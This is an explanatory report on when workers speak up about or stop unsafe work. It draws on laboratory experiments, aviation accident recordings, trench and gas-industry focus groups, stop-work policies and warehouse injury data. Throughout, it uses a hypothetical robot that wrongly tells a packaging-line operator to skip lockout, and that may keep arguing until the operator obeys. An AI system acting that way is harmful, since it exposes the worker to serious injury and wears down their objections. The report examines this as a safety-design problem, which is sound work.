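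Participants came to the laboratory for what they thought was a study of creativity. They came up with uses for a wooden plank, then helped a research assistant test ideas that had supposedly come from the previous participant. One idea was to lay the plank across two chairs as a footbridge. According to the instructions, the plank could carry 30 kg, and participants guessed on average that the assistant weighed 57 kg. The assistant then made it clear that he or she was about to walk across it. The plank was actually strong enough to hold the assistant.

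Of the 75 participants in this version, 51 said afterwards that they had been concerned, but only 26 of those 51 spoke up before the assistant stepped onto the plank. In an earlier version, in which the assistant sat on the plank, 12 of 28 concerned participants spoke up. The assistant had no power over anyone's job, and one sentence would have been enough to stop the assistant.

The concerned participants who stayed silent were more afraid of being seen as a trouble-maker, offending the assistant and making a mistake than those who spoke up. They reported these fears afterwards, so some may have been looking for a reason for their silence. In the sitting version, Noort and colleagues also had the assistant indicate to some participants that an objection would get a bad response. This made no significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

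In the first version, participants who had to sit on the plank themselves were no more likely to object than those who watched the assistant do it. This gives some reason to doubt that the risk to their own arm will make the operator speak up, though a fall from chair height is much less dangerous than the jaws. Some participants who had to sit on the plank quietly kept part of their weight on their feet. This workaround suggests that people may protect themselves without telling anyone that something is wrong.

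About one in five participants misreported whether they had spoken up, and most of them said they had when they hadn't. If airline crews and nurses misreport in the same way, they stay silent more often than the surveys indicate.

Those who spoke up were not always direct. Some told the assistant not to do it, and a few physically blocked the way. Others asked how heavy the assistant was, or remarked that the bridge should be safe for a child. A human supervisor would probably recognise these hints as objections, but a robot might take them literally, answer the question and repeat the instruction. No experiment here tested whether the worker would then object more bluntly.

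### Warnings before an accident

People in real danger speak up far more often. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021), by the same three researchers, analysed transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents. Crew members voiced a safety concern in all but two.

The finding is stronger than it may seem, because if speaking up prevents accidents, crews who stayed silent should be overrepresented in accident recordings. Suppose crews speak up in 80 of 100 equally dangerous situations, and doing so cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. There would then be eight accidents with a warning and four without, so only two-thirds of the recordings would contain a warning. For nearly all of them to contain one, crews must almost always speak up at some point when the danger is that serious.

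This doesn't contradict the survey of airline crews, because the two measure different things. The survey covered every situation in which crew members could have spoken up, including many that ended well. A recording counts as containing a warning even if the crew member gave it when the danger was obvious and it was too late to act. Similarly, an operator may find it easy to shout once the jaws start moving.

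Noort and colleagues conclude that failing to listen to concerns is at least as much of a problem as failing to raise them. They cite United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel and crashed after the crew failed to act on low-fuel warnings. They also found that crews' willingness to speak up varied with how others responded to their concerns and with power distance, the degree to which people in a society accept unequal power as normal. On the packaging line, the equivalent of listening is for the robot to stop the task or call someone when the operator says the jaws look live.

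### What training achieved

Airlines have tried to solve both problems with crew resource management, a type of teamwork training that began in the early 1980s. It teaches crews to communicate and share information about risks, and later versions also address the culture they work in. Hospitals have adopted similar training, often with scripts that junior staff can use to challenge a senior colleague.

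People say they are more willing to challenge superiors after training in speaking up. In *Walking the Plank*, Noort and colleagues cite several studies in which training on why and how to speak up reduced silence. But they point out that even studies using realistic simulations have measured the change with questionnaires before and after the course. A course that teaches people they ought to speak up will probably also make them more likely to say they would.

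The evidence that the training prevents accidents is weaker. In the cockpit recordings, speaking up and listening changed over the decades as the training spread, but only in places with low power distance. Noort and colleagues take this as a sign that the training partly works. However, aircraft, airlines and attitudes to rank also changed during that time, and every flight in the sample had an accident, so we can't tell from the recordings how many accidents the training prevented. The crews that Bienefeld and Grote studied reported staying silent half of the time, even though the industry had been running such courses for about 30 years.

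One reason may be that the training has focused on subordinates when it should have focused on leaders. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a study of hospital team leaders, criticises simulation research for trying almost entirely to make residents and nurses braver, and for neglecting what leaders do to keep them quiet. In an experiment by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, cited by Noort and colleagues, how a surgeon communicated predicted whether medical students would speak up.

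If the same is true of robots, changing how the robot behaves might encourage more objections than training operators would. Getting a proud surgeon to welcome criticism is hard, but a manufacturer could program every robot to ask for objections and stop the task when an operator raises one. Operators would still have to believe that their employer wanted objections too.

### Pressure in the trench

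Trench workers resemble the operator more than pilots or nurses do, because they do manual work under a foreman and put their own bodies at risk. Trench walls can collapse and bury anyone inside, so companies are supposed to support or slope the walls, or put a protective box in the trench. In *Trench Safety*, Flynn and Sampson (2012) asked 40 people in the US Midwest, in five discussion groups of eight, why protective equipment often goes unused. Two groups were experienced trench workers, one was apprentice carpenters, and the other two were safety trainers and safety managers.

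Some workers said they went along because they didn't know the danger. One man said he would never have got into a trench if he had known the dangers when he started. Others said they knew the danger but went along anyway. One worker explained that the foreman often learned the job before the safety rules existed and still wants it done his way, and that "if you say something, they view you as a bitcher."

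Mockery was common, and it was often about whether a man was tough enough for the job. In one story, a worker asked for a dust mask and the foreman told him to "be a man and get the job done." The person telling the story said you either join in or go around it, so workarounds were a familiar response to human bosses too.

The pressure came from experienced colleagues as well as from foremen. Older workers harassed newcomers who followed the rules, and some who gave in later did the same to the next newcomers. Rank and Jacobson's nurses may have found it easier to refuse because they could talk to colleagues, but in the trenches colleagues made refusal harder. Whether colleagues help probably depends on what they consider normal. An operator who asks the crew about the robot's advice will get good support if they always lock out, but bad advice if they never do.

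Formal rank did not guarantee obedience. One young foreman said that the experienced men he supervised wouldn't listen when he told them to follow the safety procedures, because they thought he knew less than they did. Veterans might also ignore a robot that correctly told them to lock out a machine, but they would find it easy to accept its advice to skip lockout because they already wanted to skip it.

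Workers also feared losing their jobs. They described companies that tolerated shortcuts when a deadline was close and then punished people for breaking safety rules once it had passed. A worker in such a company can't tell from the written rules whether they'll be praised or get in trouble for refusing an unsafe order.

These accounts can't show how often workers gave in, or whether mockery mattered more than the fear of dismissal. Participants spoke in front of others in the same trade and sometimes described what had happened to someone else. But interviews elsewhere in construction suggest similar social pressure. *The Risk-Taking Propensity of Construction Workers* includes an account of a team that had an accident, in which workers didn't want others to isolate or blame them for asking for extra safety measures.

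### A supervisor and a robot compared

The experiments with file renaming and radar images suggest that people obey a robot less than they obey a human in charge, but don't show why. A robot differs from a supervisor in several ways. Some should make an operator more willing to object, while others should make objecting harder.

Embarrassment should deter people less from challenging a robot than from challenging a human supervisor. An operator who wrongly insists to a supervisor that the jaws are live looks foolish, but nobody else has to hear the operator make the same mistake with a robot. The silent participants in the plank experiment were more worried about making a mistake, which offers some indirect support for this. However, much of the embarrassment in the trenches came from the crew. If a robot argues aloud beside a busy line, the crew can still hear and laugh, so replacing the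 supervisor removes only one of the people whose opinion the operator cares about.

Workers should also find it easier to challenge a robot than a human superior because they have less reason to fear offending it. The airline crews worried about damaging relationships, but a worker has no such relationship with a robot. In *The ideal-reality gap*, a study of nurse managers, one manager said that a concern must not sound accusatory. Workers could be as blunt as they liked with a robot, unless a supervisor had chosen it and took criticism of it personally. No experiment here directly compared how people challenge robots and human superiors.

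A supervisor can explain an order or bargain over it, which could help or hinder a worker's objection. An operator who asks for five minutes to lock out a machine may get a supervisor to agree, and is more likely to ask if agreement seems possible. People who expect a robot to repeat its instruction whatever they say have less reason to object, just as some airline crew members kept quiet because they thought speaking up would achieve nothing. But supervisors can also use explanations to talk people out of a good objection. Dr Smith's hurry and his promise to sign the form may have made his order easier to accept. A robot with a language model could also give such reasons, and keep giving them for as long as the worker argued. The Manitoba participants bargained with their robot and often went back to work, so workers who can argue with a robot may still end up obeying it.

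Supervisors can also choose to overlook a refusal. A foreman may grumble but let the operator lock out the machine and never mention it again. A robot can't do this unless someone has designed it to, and operators who know that every refusal will count against them may prefer to comply or find a quiet workaround, which should reduce open challenges. But discretion also lets a foreman punish people informally, by mocking them or giving them the worst jobs, so a robot with fixed rules could be fairer. The trench workers' complaints about uneven enforcement make both effects plausible, but Flynn and Sampson didn't compare supervisors with and without discretion.

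There is more evidence about the effect of a superior's presence on site. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that the distance between participant and experimenter was one of eight factors that influenced whether people went to the highest shock. Dolinski and Grzyb found more obedience when the experimenter was in the room. A member of a healthcare team interviewed for *Exploring psychological safety in healthcare teams to inform the development of interventions* said that colleagues were reluctant to speak up when their leader was present. A supervisor may visit the packaging line a few times in a shift, but the robot is there for every jam. Its presence should make workers less likely to challenge its instructions and make it harder for them to work around those instructions in secret.

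But a superior doesn't have to be present to be obeyed, since Hofling's nurses obeyed a stranger on the telephone. A superior's presence can also make work safer. In *The Risk-Taking Propensity of Construction Workers*, members of an especially safe team said that their supervisors' inspections discouraged them from taking risks. People who are being watched probably lean towards whatever they think the watcher wants, so a robot that insisted on lockout could make the line safer by standing next to it all day.

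The effect of recording the exchange is harder to judge. A conversation with a foreman usually leaves no record. A robot's log could deter workers who fear how managers will use it, like those at the non-unionised factory, but it could also protect an operator by proving that the robot told them to skip lockout. Dr Smith gave his order by telephone and promised to sign for it later, so a nurse who obeyed would have had nothing in writing if he had denied it. Airline crews speak up with a recorder running, but that recorder is there to help explain accidents, not to show managers who slowed down a shift. Without a comparison of recorded and unrecorded objections, we can't tell whether a log would make workers more or less likely to object, but the answer probably depends on who could read it.

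Replacing a supervisor with a robot might therefore help some workers more than others. Workers who fear being labelled troublemakers, as the first officers did, might find it easier to contradict a machine. But those who mainly fear punishment, like the flight attendants, would gain little, because the employer could still punish them and might now have a record of exactly what they said.

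## When do workers actually stop unsafe work?

Many employers in dangerous industries give their workers stop-work authority and promise not to punish anyone who uses it. In principle, this removes much of what stops workers from challenging a superior. An operator with this authority could refuse a robot's instruction without first having to persuade anyone. It is less clear when workers use it, and two of the most relevant studies give very different impressions of how hard it is to stop work.

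### How a stop should work

NIST's *Stop Work* (2024), the procedure for staff at a US government research agency, covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure someone before the usual channels could deal with them. Workers who reasonably believe they face such a danger and can't remove it on the spot have to stop. They keep a safe distance, tell anyone else who is exposed to stop, and put up signs, tape or cones so that nobody walks into the hazard or restarts the job by accident. Then they notify the line manager.

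The manager must evaluate the concern before work resumes. If the danger is real, the job needs a new or revised hazard review and fresh authorisation. If the manager decides it isn't, they explain why and tell staff to restart. A worker who still disagrees reports this to the chief safety officer and requests an inspection.

US law requires offshore oil and gas operators to have a stop-work policy. Under the rule in the eCFR, anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and work can resume only when the person with final authority on the facility decides that there is no longer any danger. That decision must then be put in writing.

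In both procedures, workers stop first and a person reviews the decision afterwards. *Stopping Work is a Leadership Skill*, an article in the construction trade publication Roads & Bridges, argues that making people ask for permission first weakens their authority to stop work. A robot could also weaken it if the operator objects and the robot only repeats that lockout isn't needed, because nobody has reviewed the objection.

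These procedures don't fit the packaging line well, because the jam has already stopped it and the operator wants to keep it stopped long enough to lock it out. An operator with a lock can also remove the danger immediately, and a rule like NIST's wouldn't then require them to declare a stop. They could therefore quietly disregard the robot's advice and still comply with the policy.

### A permission that is also a duty

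The NIST procedure says staff "shall" stop unsafe work, and a 2024 revision changed its wording from urging them to stop to instructing them to. The offshore rule gives workers the "responsibility" as well as the authority to stop. Employers often ask workers to sign a pledge that they will stop unsafe work. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) points out that the pledge can also be used to hold workers accountable after an accident.

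After a fire at the Tosco Avon refinery in California killed four people and critically injured another in 1999, management said that the workers, who were replacing a pipe, had the authority to stop the job and should have done so. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board responded that planning a job well prevents accidents better than relying on workers to stop it, and repeated this in its *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015), about a later fire. By the time workers have to decide whether to stop, the board argued, the pressure to finish is usually greater, idle contractors are costing money, and the workers may have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions.

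After an injury on the packaging line, an employer could use the same argument, that the operator had the authority to refuse even though the robot may have said lockout wasn't needed. Knowing about that authority in advance might encourage an operator who sees the danger to stop. But the authority wouldn't help an operator who hasn't noticed anything wrong, like most of the Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis, and it would make that operator easier to blame.

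### Doubts that never became a stop

In August 2012, a pipe began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The company kept the unit running while people removed insulation from the pipe, which later ruptured and caught fire. Chevron had a stop-work policy that covered everyone there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that some of those involved were uncomfortable with the work and some recommended shutting the unit down, but nobody formally used their authority to stop the work.

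One employee told investigators that they had given their opinion and walked away because the decision belonged to the head operator. Another had asked whether the crew should stop and think again, since the leak might be higher up the pipe than everyone assumed. A manager replied that this was an emergency and the work had to be done immediately. Everybody else seemed to agree, so the second employee gave up, explaining, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

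Both employees had noticed a danger and spoken up about it, so neither was silent in the sense researchers usually mean. However, they only made suggestions and did not go on to refuse.

Chevron disputes the board's account of its safety culture, saying that several of its surveys showed employees and contractors felt supported (Insurance Journal, 2015). Even if they did, people can feel supported in general and still be unwilling to shut down a refinery unit in front of their managers. The board acknowledges that workers at Richmond had successfully used the policy for smaller problems, such as a skipped step in a procedure, bad weather or the wrong protective equipment. Insisting on lockout for a jammed carton is closer to those cases than to shutting down a refinery unit.

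The number of people present may have made it harder to stop the work. People are less likely to step in when others are there, partly because each assumes that somebody else will. A commentary from IRMI, which publishes material on risk and insurance, applies this bystander effect to stop-work authority. It cites an experiment by the psychologists Darley and Latané in which 70% of people helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, compared with about 40% when others were present.

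People also take others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. If everyone in a group hides their doubts, each person may conclude that the rest have none. The second Chevron employee thought everybody agreed with the manager, but the board's interviews show that others were uneasy too.

An operator alone with a robot has no colleagues who might act first, but might treat the robot as another witness and assume that its sensors would have triggered an alarm if the jaws were powered. The bystander experiments used people as the other witnesses, so it is uncertain whether a robot's calm voice would reassure anyone in the same way.

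The IRMI commentary suggests that workers may also be unsure what their supervisors will count as serious enough to justify a stop, and may worry that someone will later call it an overreaction. The policy's wording affects how much of a problem this is. NIST and the offshore rule both require an imminent danger, which is hard to be sure of when a live machine looks dead. One of the sample policies that IRMI quotes lets employees stop over "concerns or questions" about the control of a risk. Under that wording, the operator could stop because they didn't know whether the jaws had power.

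The Chemical Safety Board prefers to decide beforehand when work should stop. After the fire, Chevron wrote a protocol for leaking pipes, so that people would only have to check whether a leak met set criteria for a shutdown instead of weighing the risk during an emergency. An equivalent rule for the packaging line would require lockout for any jam behind the guard, regardless of the robot's instructions.

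Company records make it difficult to tell whether a stop-work policy is working. The IRMI commentary describes a safety manager who credited one with improving his construction company's safety record. He had proposed it after joining the company about ten years earlier, but couldn't recall work ever being stopped. Workers had told him about discussing safety with each other. They may have been settling problems without calling it a stop, or they may have been continuing unsafe work.

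### What gas workers said about stopping

In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) asked what helps or hinders workers who want to stop an unsafe task. They held ten focus groups with people in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry.

Rule violations gave workers a reason to stop their own work or tell others to stop. The obstacles included fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about how dangerous the job was, and doubts that anyone would find them credible. Their experience and job security also mattered. Workers found it easier to stop when management and their team generally supported them, and when they could cite a specific procedure or the stop-work policy.

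Weber and colleagues concluded that whether workers stop unsafe work depends on more than their individual willingness, and that formal authority to stop work needs a supportive environment. They also found that stopping can mean abandoning one's own task, stopping somebody else's, or transferring the job to another person.

On the packaging line, an operator could cite the lockout rule. Saying "I have to lock this out" is easier than saying "I think you're wrong", and it doesn't require the operator to know more about the machine than the robot does. Citing the rule would work less well if the robot answered that this jam fell under the exception for minor servicing, because the operator would then have to argue about whether the exception applied.

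People in focus groups can only report what they remember and are willing to say in front of colleagues. David Provan, one of the researchers, acknowledged in "How are stop work decisions made?", an episode of the podcast *The Safety of Work*, that his team never watched anybody decide to stop. People asked about stopping for safety are also likely to think of times when it was a struggle. If they regularly put off a job until they had the right equipment, they might not mention it, because it wouldn't have felt like a stop.

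### Three months at a water utility

Jop Havinga, the podcast's guest, came across such decisions by accident while spending three months inside an Australian water utility to find out how its safety management system affected frontline work. He recalls overhearing two fairly new workers discuss how often they should stop. They had learned not to do noisy jobs at night, and not to worry about handing a big job to the next crew. Havinga realised he had been watching people make these decisions all along, and later went back through his notes and interviews to find examples.

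Havinga and colleagues defined a stop-work decision as any case in which a crew considered not finishing a job at the assigned time and with the usual crew, or decided not to. Most of their evidence comes from six maintenance crews, ten operators in total. They fixed burst mains, leaking pipes and faulty valves, often beside traffic. Some operators worked alone with a truck, and others in pairs with an excavator. Havinga rode in the passenger seat, watched the work and asked questions between jobs.

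On more than half of the days that Havinga observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators working alone handed over almost half of their jobs, in whole or in part, sometimes after only looking at the site. Pairs handed over a similar share of jobs without starting them, but never left one half done.

Operators usually stopped work by giving the job back to the dispatchers who had assigned it, with a note of what the next crew would need. In the cases Havinga saw, they stopped because a bigger crew or different equipment would make the job easier, because the work would outlast the shift, or because it would cut off many customers' water at a busy time such as dinner. Operators also mentioned stopping because they were tired or couldn't diagnose the fault.

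Many of these decisions made the work safer. A bigger crew can handle heavy equipment with less strain, and a fresh crew is less likely to make mistakes than one at the end of its shift. But the operators didn't think of these as safety decisions. They were working out the best way to get each job done, and learning when to hand one over was part of learning the trade.

### Why checklists hardly ever stopped a job

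The utility also had formal rules for when to stop. Before a hazardous activity, the lead operator used a checklist on a tablet to mark whether each precaution was in place. The utility expected crews to cancel the work or get special permission if they couldn't meet a requirement.

All but one of the crews said that at least one checklist they had filled in that day contained items impossible to carry out. Some ticked those items, some put a cross next to them and others left them blank. Crews also disagreed about what the items meant, such as which tools counted as machinery and who counted as an "authorised person". Despite these differences, they did the job in much the same way.

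The crews carried on because they thought no crew could complete the checklist items they had found impossible, given the company's tools and the way the job had to be done. If they had handed the job over, the next crew would have faced the same conditions and checklist, so stopping would have delayed the work without making anybody safer.

They treated vehicle inspections similarly. One operator estimated that a pair would need two hours to inspect its truck, trailer and excavator thoroughly at the start of a shift. Crews said that taking that long would draw comments from supervisors and dispatchers, that they lacked the skill to judge some parts, and that the depots had nowhere to clean a dirty vehicle. They generally considered the checks relevant but did the slow or difficult ones less carefully.

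Havinga saw only one safety requirement stop a job. An operator arrived at a site, realised that it was inside a rail corridor, and called the dispatchers and his supervisor to say that he needed a rail observer. He knew this requirement by heart and hadn't opened the rail corridor checklist, which included it. He also knew that somebody could arrange for an observer, so stopping would change the conditions for the next crew.

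This fits the Chemical Safety Board's preference for criteria set in advance, but a clear rule may stop a job only if somebody can supply what the rule requires. A single case is weak evidence for that, though the many ignored checklist items are consistent with it.

### What made stopping easy

The crews didn't have to persuade anyone when they handed a job back. Dispatchers often relied on vague reports from the public and expected some crews to arrive without the right equipment, so handing a job back wasn't unusual. One operator called "zero harm" just a motto, but said people took you seriously if you stopped because something felt unsafe. Others knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue without getting in trouble.

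Crews found it harder to stop when stopping would cause problems for somebody else. They felt more pressure to continue if a fault had cut off a customer's water than if it had only made the grass wet. They disliked leaving a job after digging a hole, because the next crew would have to dig it again or the public might fall in. At the most remote depot, where people usually heard what happened to the jobs they handed back, operators talked more about the strain that handing jobs back put on their colleagues. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they generally carried on after discussing it with the dispatchers.

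Workers didn't always hand over the job, even when a better-equipped crew existed. One pair was using older equipment to look for a blockage near a house, and considered a method that could damage the pipes. A crew with newer tools could have avoided that risk. The pair thought about handing over the job, but changed its plan to reduce the risk and continued.

### Do workers lack courage?

Stop-work pledges and assertiveness training are based on the idea that workers find it hard to decide to stop, and need permission or nerve to do so. A 2010 study cited by the Chemical Safety Board gives this some support. The RAD Group, a consultancy, studied 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services. They intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw, because they expected the other person to become angry or defensive, or didn't believe they could stop the work.

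The water crews needed little courage to stop work, because nobody opposed them. The two studies largely measured different things, so they don't show that the water crews were braver than the gas workers or that the gas workers were exaggerating. Weber and colleagues asked about stopping tasks that workers considered unsafe, whereas Havinga and colleagues also counted a crew that put off a repair so that families could cook dinner. That broader definition was bound to include more stops, and easier ones.

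On the Safety of Work podcast, Provan asked Havinga about a pilot who refuses to take off with 300 passengers on board and an operator who shuts down a nuclear power station. Havinga granted that such hard decisions to stop exist too, but said companies could avoid many of them by organising work differently, so that people decide how to do a job instead of whether to defy someone. This is plausible, but his evidence from the water utility can't prove it, because he didn't compare the utility with a workplace organised in another way.

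The two studies agree on more than their results suggest, but they aren't fully independent because Andrew Rae worked on both. Gas workers said support from managers and colleagues made it easier to stop, and the water crews had that support. The gas workers also described transferring unsafe jobs, which the water crews did several times a week. Courage probably matters most where workers lack support and alternatives such as transferring the job.

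The water utility may also have been an unusually good employer. Its operators trusted it to take their concerns seriously, and it let a researcher follow them for three months. If each crew had one or two members, as was normal there, only two of the six crews were people working alone. The finding that lone operators handed over almost half of their jobs could therefore be based on just two people. We also don't know how many accidents the handovers prevented.

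More recent research is inconclusive. Sands, Wetzel and Tatum (2025), in *Toward an Understanding of Construction Workers' Decision to Stop Work*, asked 40 people with experience of working in hot conditions what they do when they develop symptoms such as dizziness. Thirty-two said they stop, six said they continue until somebody tells them to stop, and two said they keep working. But 12 of the 40 were safety experts, and half had never had any of the symptoms, so many of them were predicting what they would do. Seventeen named fear of losing their job as something that keeps them from stopping.

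The participants said they were more likely to stop for a racing pulse or confusion than for extreme thirst. If people need an alarming sign before they stop, the packaging line is a bad place to rely on them to stop, because a machine with air trapped behind a jaw may show no sign of danger.

### A cord that calls for help

Car factories have a device that makes stopping routine. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the end of the current work cycle and stops there only if the leader can't resolve the problem in time (Lean Blog, *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message*, 2026). The leader may have 5 to 30 seconds, according to another Lean Blog post (2026).

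The worker who pulls the cord therefore only has to decide that they want someone to look at the problem, not that it justifies stopping the line. A second person shares responsibility for what happens next. The water crews' calls to their dispatchers worked in a similar way.

But having somebody to call isn't enough. According to BBC figures from around 2007, workers at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it about twice. Even if Toyota's plant had ten times as many workers, each would have pulled it 100 times as often. Yet Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had trained team leaders to respond when someone pulled the cord (Lean Blog, 2007). The explanation given at the time was that generations of mistrust between workers and managers had left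 people unwilling to use it.

The figures are old and don't show how many problems each plant had. Workers may also pull the cord for a badly fitted part rather than a danger. Still, a gap that large suggests that workers who distrust their managers may not call for help even when it is available. How supervisors respond to these calls may also affect safety. *Speaking up under constraints*, a study of young construction workers, cites evidence that young workers whose supervisors respond well to their concerns have fewer injuries afterwards.

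### Handing over the jam

None of the workers in these studies took instructions from a robot. The closest thing was the checklist on the water crews' tablets, so applying the findings to the packaging line is inference. If the robot shows each step on a screen and prompts the operator to confirm it, operators may come to treat the steps as the crews treated their checklists, tapping "done" and clearing the jam however they think best.

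A habit of ignoring instructions could protect an operator who knows the machine and locks it out even when the robot omits that step. But the crews ignored precautions they considered unworkable in order to get the job finished. The robot's bad instruction leaves out a precaution and gets the job finished sooner, so an operator with the same habit has less reason to ignore it. The habit could also be dangerous when the robot's instruction is correct. If the robot tells the operator to lock out the machine and the nearest lock is at the other end of the building, the operator might confirm the step without doing it and reach in.

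A robot could also take away an advantage that made stopping easy for the water crews. Only they could see the job, so dispatchers had little choice but to accept their description. On the packaging line, the robot has its own sensors and log, and a manager could use those records to question the operator's account. An operator who expects to have to justify a stop is in much the same position as the gas workers.

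Operators should find it easier to stop if they can press a button to reach a maintenance technician who will bring a lock, release the trapped air or clear the carton with a tool. They can then say that the jam is a job for maintenance, as the water crews said that a burst pipe was a job for an excavator, without having to prove that the robot's instruction is wrong. A technician has to be available even at the end of a late shift, since even the water crews carried on with urgent jobs when nobody could take over.

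If the operator can contact only the robot, there is nobody else to hand the job to. The operator can follow the robot's instruction, argue with it, or leave the line stopped while it repeats the instruction. Refusing would then look like choosing to miss the target, whereas with a technician on call, the operator would only be choosing who clears the jam and how.

However, easy handovers can leave the underlying problem unreported. The water crews told dispatchers what the next crew would need, but put little effort into explaining what had gone wrong, and the impossible items stayed on the checklists. An operator who calls maintenance for every difficult jam might stay safe for years without anyone finding out what the robot has been telling people to do. The technician could fix that by asking on arrival what the robot said to do, and sending the answer to someone who can change its instructions.

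## How does production pressure change the choice?

Production pressure, the push from targets, supervisors or co-workers to keep output up, gives workers more reason not to stop, but it doesn't make the machine any less dangerous. Even with a technician on call, clearing the jam safely takes longer than reaching in. Everyone on the packaging line can see that delay, and the robot can time it to the second, but no one can see whether it prevented an injury.

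Furst (2022) notes in *The 'stop work authority' approach* that completion targets can lead crews to take risks. When a stop prevents an accident, there is no evidence that it was needed, so an operator who locks out a machine and clears a carton unharmed can't disprove a supervisor who calls the stop an overreaction.

### What ten minutes cost

When a bonus depends on output, a safety delay can cost the operator money as well as the company. In an invented example, locking out a machine takes ten minutes longer than reaching into it. The line packs 40 cartons a minute and the company makes 15 cents on each, so the delay costs the company $60. The operator gets a $40 bonus for meeting the shift's target, and has a 50% chance of meeting it after reaching in but only a 10% chance after locking out. Locking out therefore costs the operator an average of 0.4 × $40 = $16, which the company saves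 in bonus payments.

Suppose also that reaching in injures the operator once in every 10,000 times. An injury costs the company $300,000 in fines, insurance and lost production. It costs the operator the equivalent of $500,000 in uncompensated pain and lost earnings. On average, then, each reach costs the company $30 and the operator $50.

| Invented example | Operator | Company | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
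| Average cost of locking out | $16 | $44 | $60 |
| Average injury cost avoided | $50 | $30 | $80 |

Locking out is better for the operator, and for the operator and company combined. But if the company counted only its own money, it would be $14 better off if the operator reached in without locking out. The lockout rule forbids that, and many employers wouldn't want the operator to take that risk, but this company has little financial reason to give the operator more time.

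Production pressure can reverse the operator's choice too. Suppose losing the job would cost the operator $10,000, and they believe that missing the target makes this one percentage point more likely. Each miss then costs them another $100 on average. Locking out makes a miss 40 percentage points more likely, so it costs them another $40. The total cost of locking out is now $56, more than the $50 of injury costs it avoids.

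A run of luck can have the same effect. An operator who has cleared hundreds of jams unharmed might put the chance of injury at 1 in 100,000. The expected cost of an injury is then only $5, less than the expected loss of bonus. Few operators would do this arithmetic, and many would refuse to put a dollar value on an arm, but a small bonus or a vague threat can still outweigh a severe injury that seems rare enough.

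Managers may see even less of the danger. If this jam happened five times a day on 250 days a year and everybody reached in, someone would be injured about once every eight years. A manager who stayed for three years would have a 69% chance of never seeing an injury. If everybody locked out instead, the same manager would see 208 hours of delay every year.

### More accidents, fewer reports

Surveys of workers suggest that pressure leads to more accidents. For *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, Probst and Graso (2013) surveyed 212 copper miners in the south-western United States. The miners averaged 2.84 accidents each but reported only 0.49, or about one in six. Those who felt more production pressure had more accidents and reported fewer of them.

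Production pressure can make a dangerous plant look safe when it increases accidents but reduces reports. Suppose workers at a relaxed plant have 100 accidents and report 40, while those at a pressured plant have 200 and report 30. The pressured plant would have the better record despite having twice as many accidents. On the packaging line, if nobody reported a bruised hand, the robot's advice would go uncorrected.

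The miners described both their accidents and the pressure they felt, so some may have blamed pressure because they had been hurt. A larger survey has a similar weakness but gives a better idea of how strong the link is. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* (Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,375 employees of 33 organisations about how often they took risks, such as ignoring safety regulations or going without protective equipment, and how far their organisation put production ahead of everything else.

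The correlation between pressure and risky behaviour was 0.60 among organisations and 0.37 among individuals, so differences in pressure could account for about 14% of the differences in individuals' behaviour. Where an organisation's average pressure score was one point higher on a seven-point scale, its employees scored about 0.44 points higher for risky behaviour on a five-point scale, after allowing for workload and safety climate (employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety).

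Pressure and safety climate were almost unrelated, so some organisations pushed hard for output while taking safety seriously. Pressure seemed to do less harm there. In Ghezzi and colleagues' model, the 0.44-point increase would shrink to about 0.19 in an organisation with a safety climate one standard deviation above average, and grow to about 0.69 in one equally far below. These figures are rough because they come from only 33 organisations, but they suggest that a plant can push for output without its workers taking many more risks, provided the workers believe management is sincere about safety.

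Some of the pressure comes from colleagues. *The Impact of Coworkers’ Safety Violations on an Individual Worker* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 345 construction workers in China. It separated routine violations, in which people cut corners to save time or effort, from violations with causes such as a lack of the right equipment. Workers were more likely to copy their colleagues' routine violations. Those whose colleagues often cut corners felt more production pressure and were more torn about following the rules.

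Liang and colleagues suggest that because construction tasks depend on each other, a careful worker can hold up the rest of the crew and seem uncooperative. An operator whose colleagues clear jams in two minutes may likewise feel slow for taking twelve, even if no manager has complained. The survey can't show whether seeing others cut corners leads people to do it themselves, since people who already cut corners may notice it more in others.

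### When the robot sets the pace

A human supervisor can create all of this pressure, but a robot can also set the speed of the work, record every delay and repeat a demand without getting tired or embarrassed. The best evidence on pace comes from warehouses, because in many of them robots bring containers of goods to a worker, who picks out the items without walking to the shelves.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe injuries in warehouses that used robots. The data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, made people miss work. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that might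 put somebody on lighter duties, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025).

One kind of injury can decrease while the other increases because they come from different parts of the job. Robots take over the heavy lifting and long walks, which removes many of workers' chances to fall or drop something. But the workers then make fewer kinds of movement and repeat them faster, which strains the same joints all day.

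Whether total injuries rise depends on how many were severe to begin with. If those percentages applied, a warehouse with 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries would go from 200 to 237, while one with 200 severe and 50 non-severe injuries would go from 250 to about 209. The total rises unless severe injuries initially outnumber non-severe ones by nearly two to one. A company could therefore truthfully say that its robots prevent serious injuries even as its total injuries rise.

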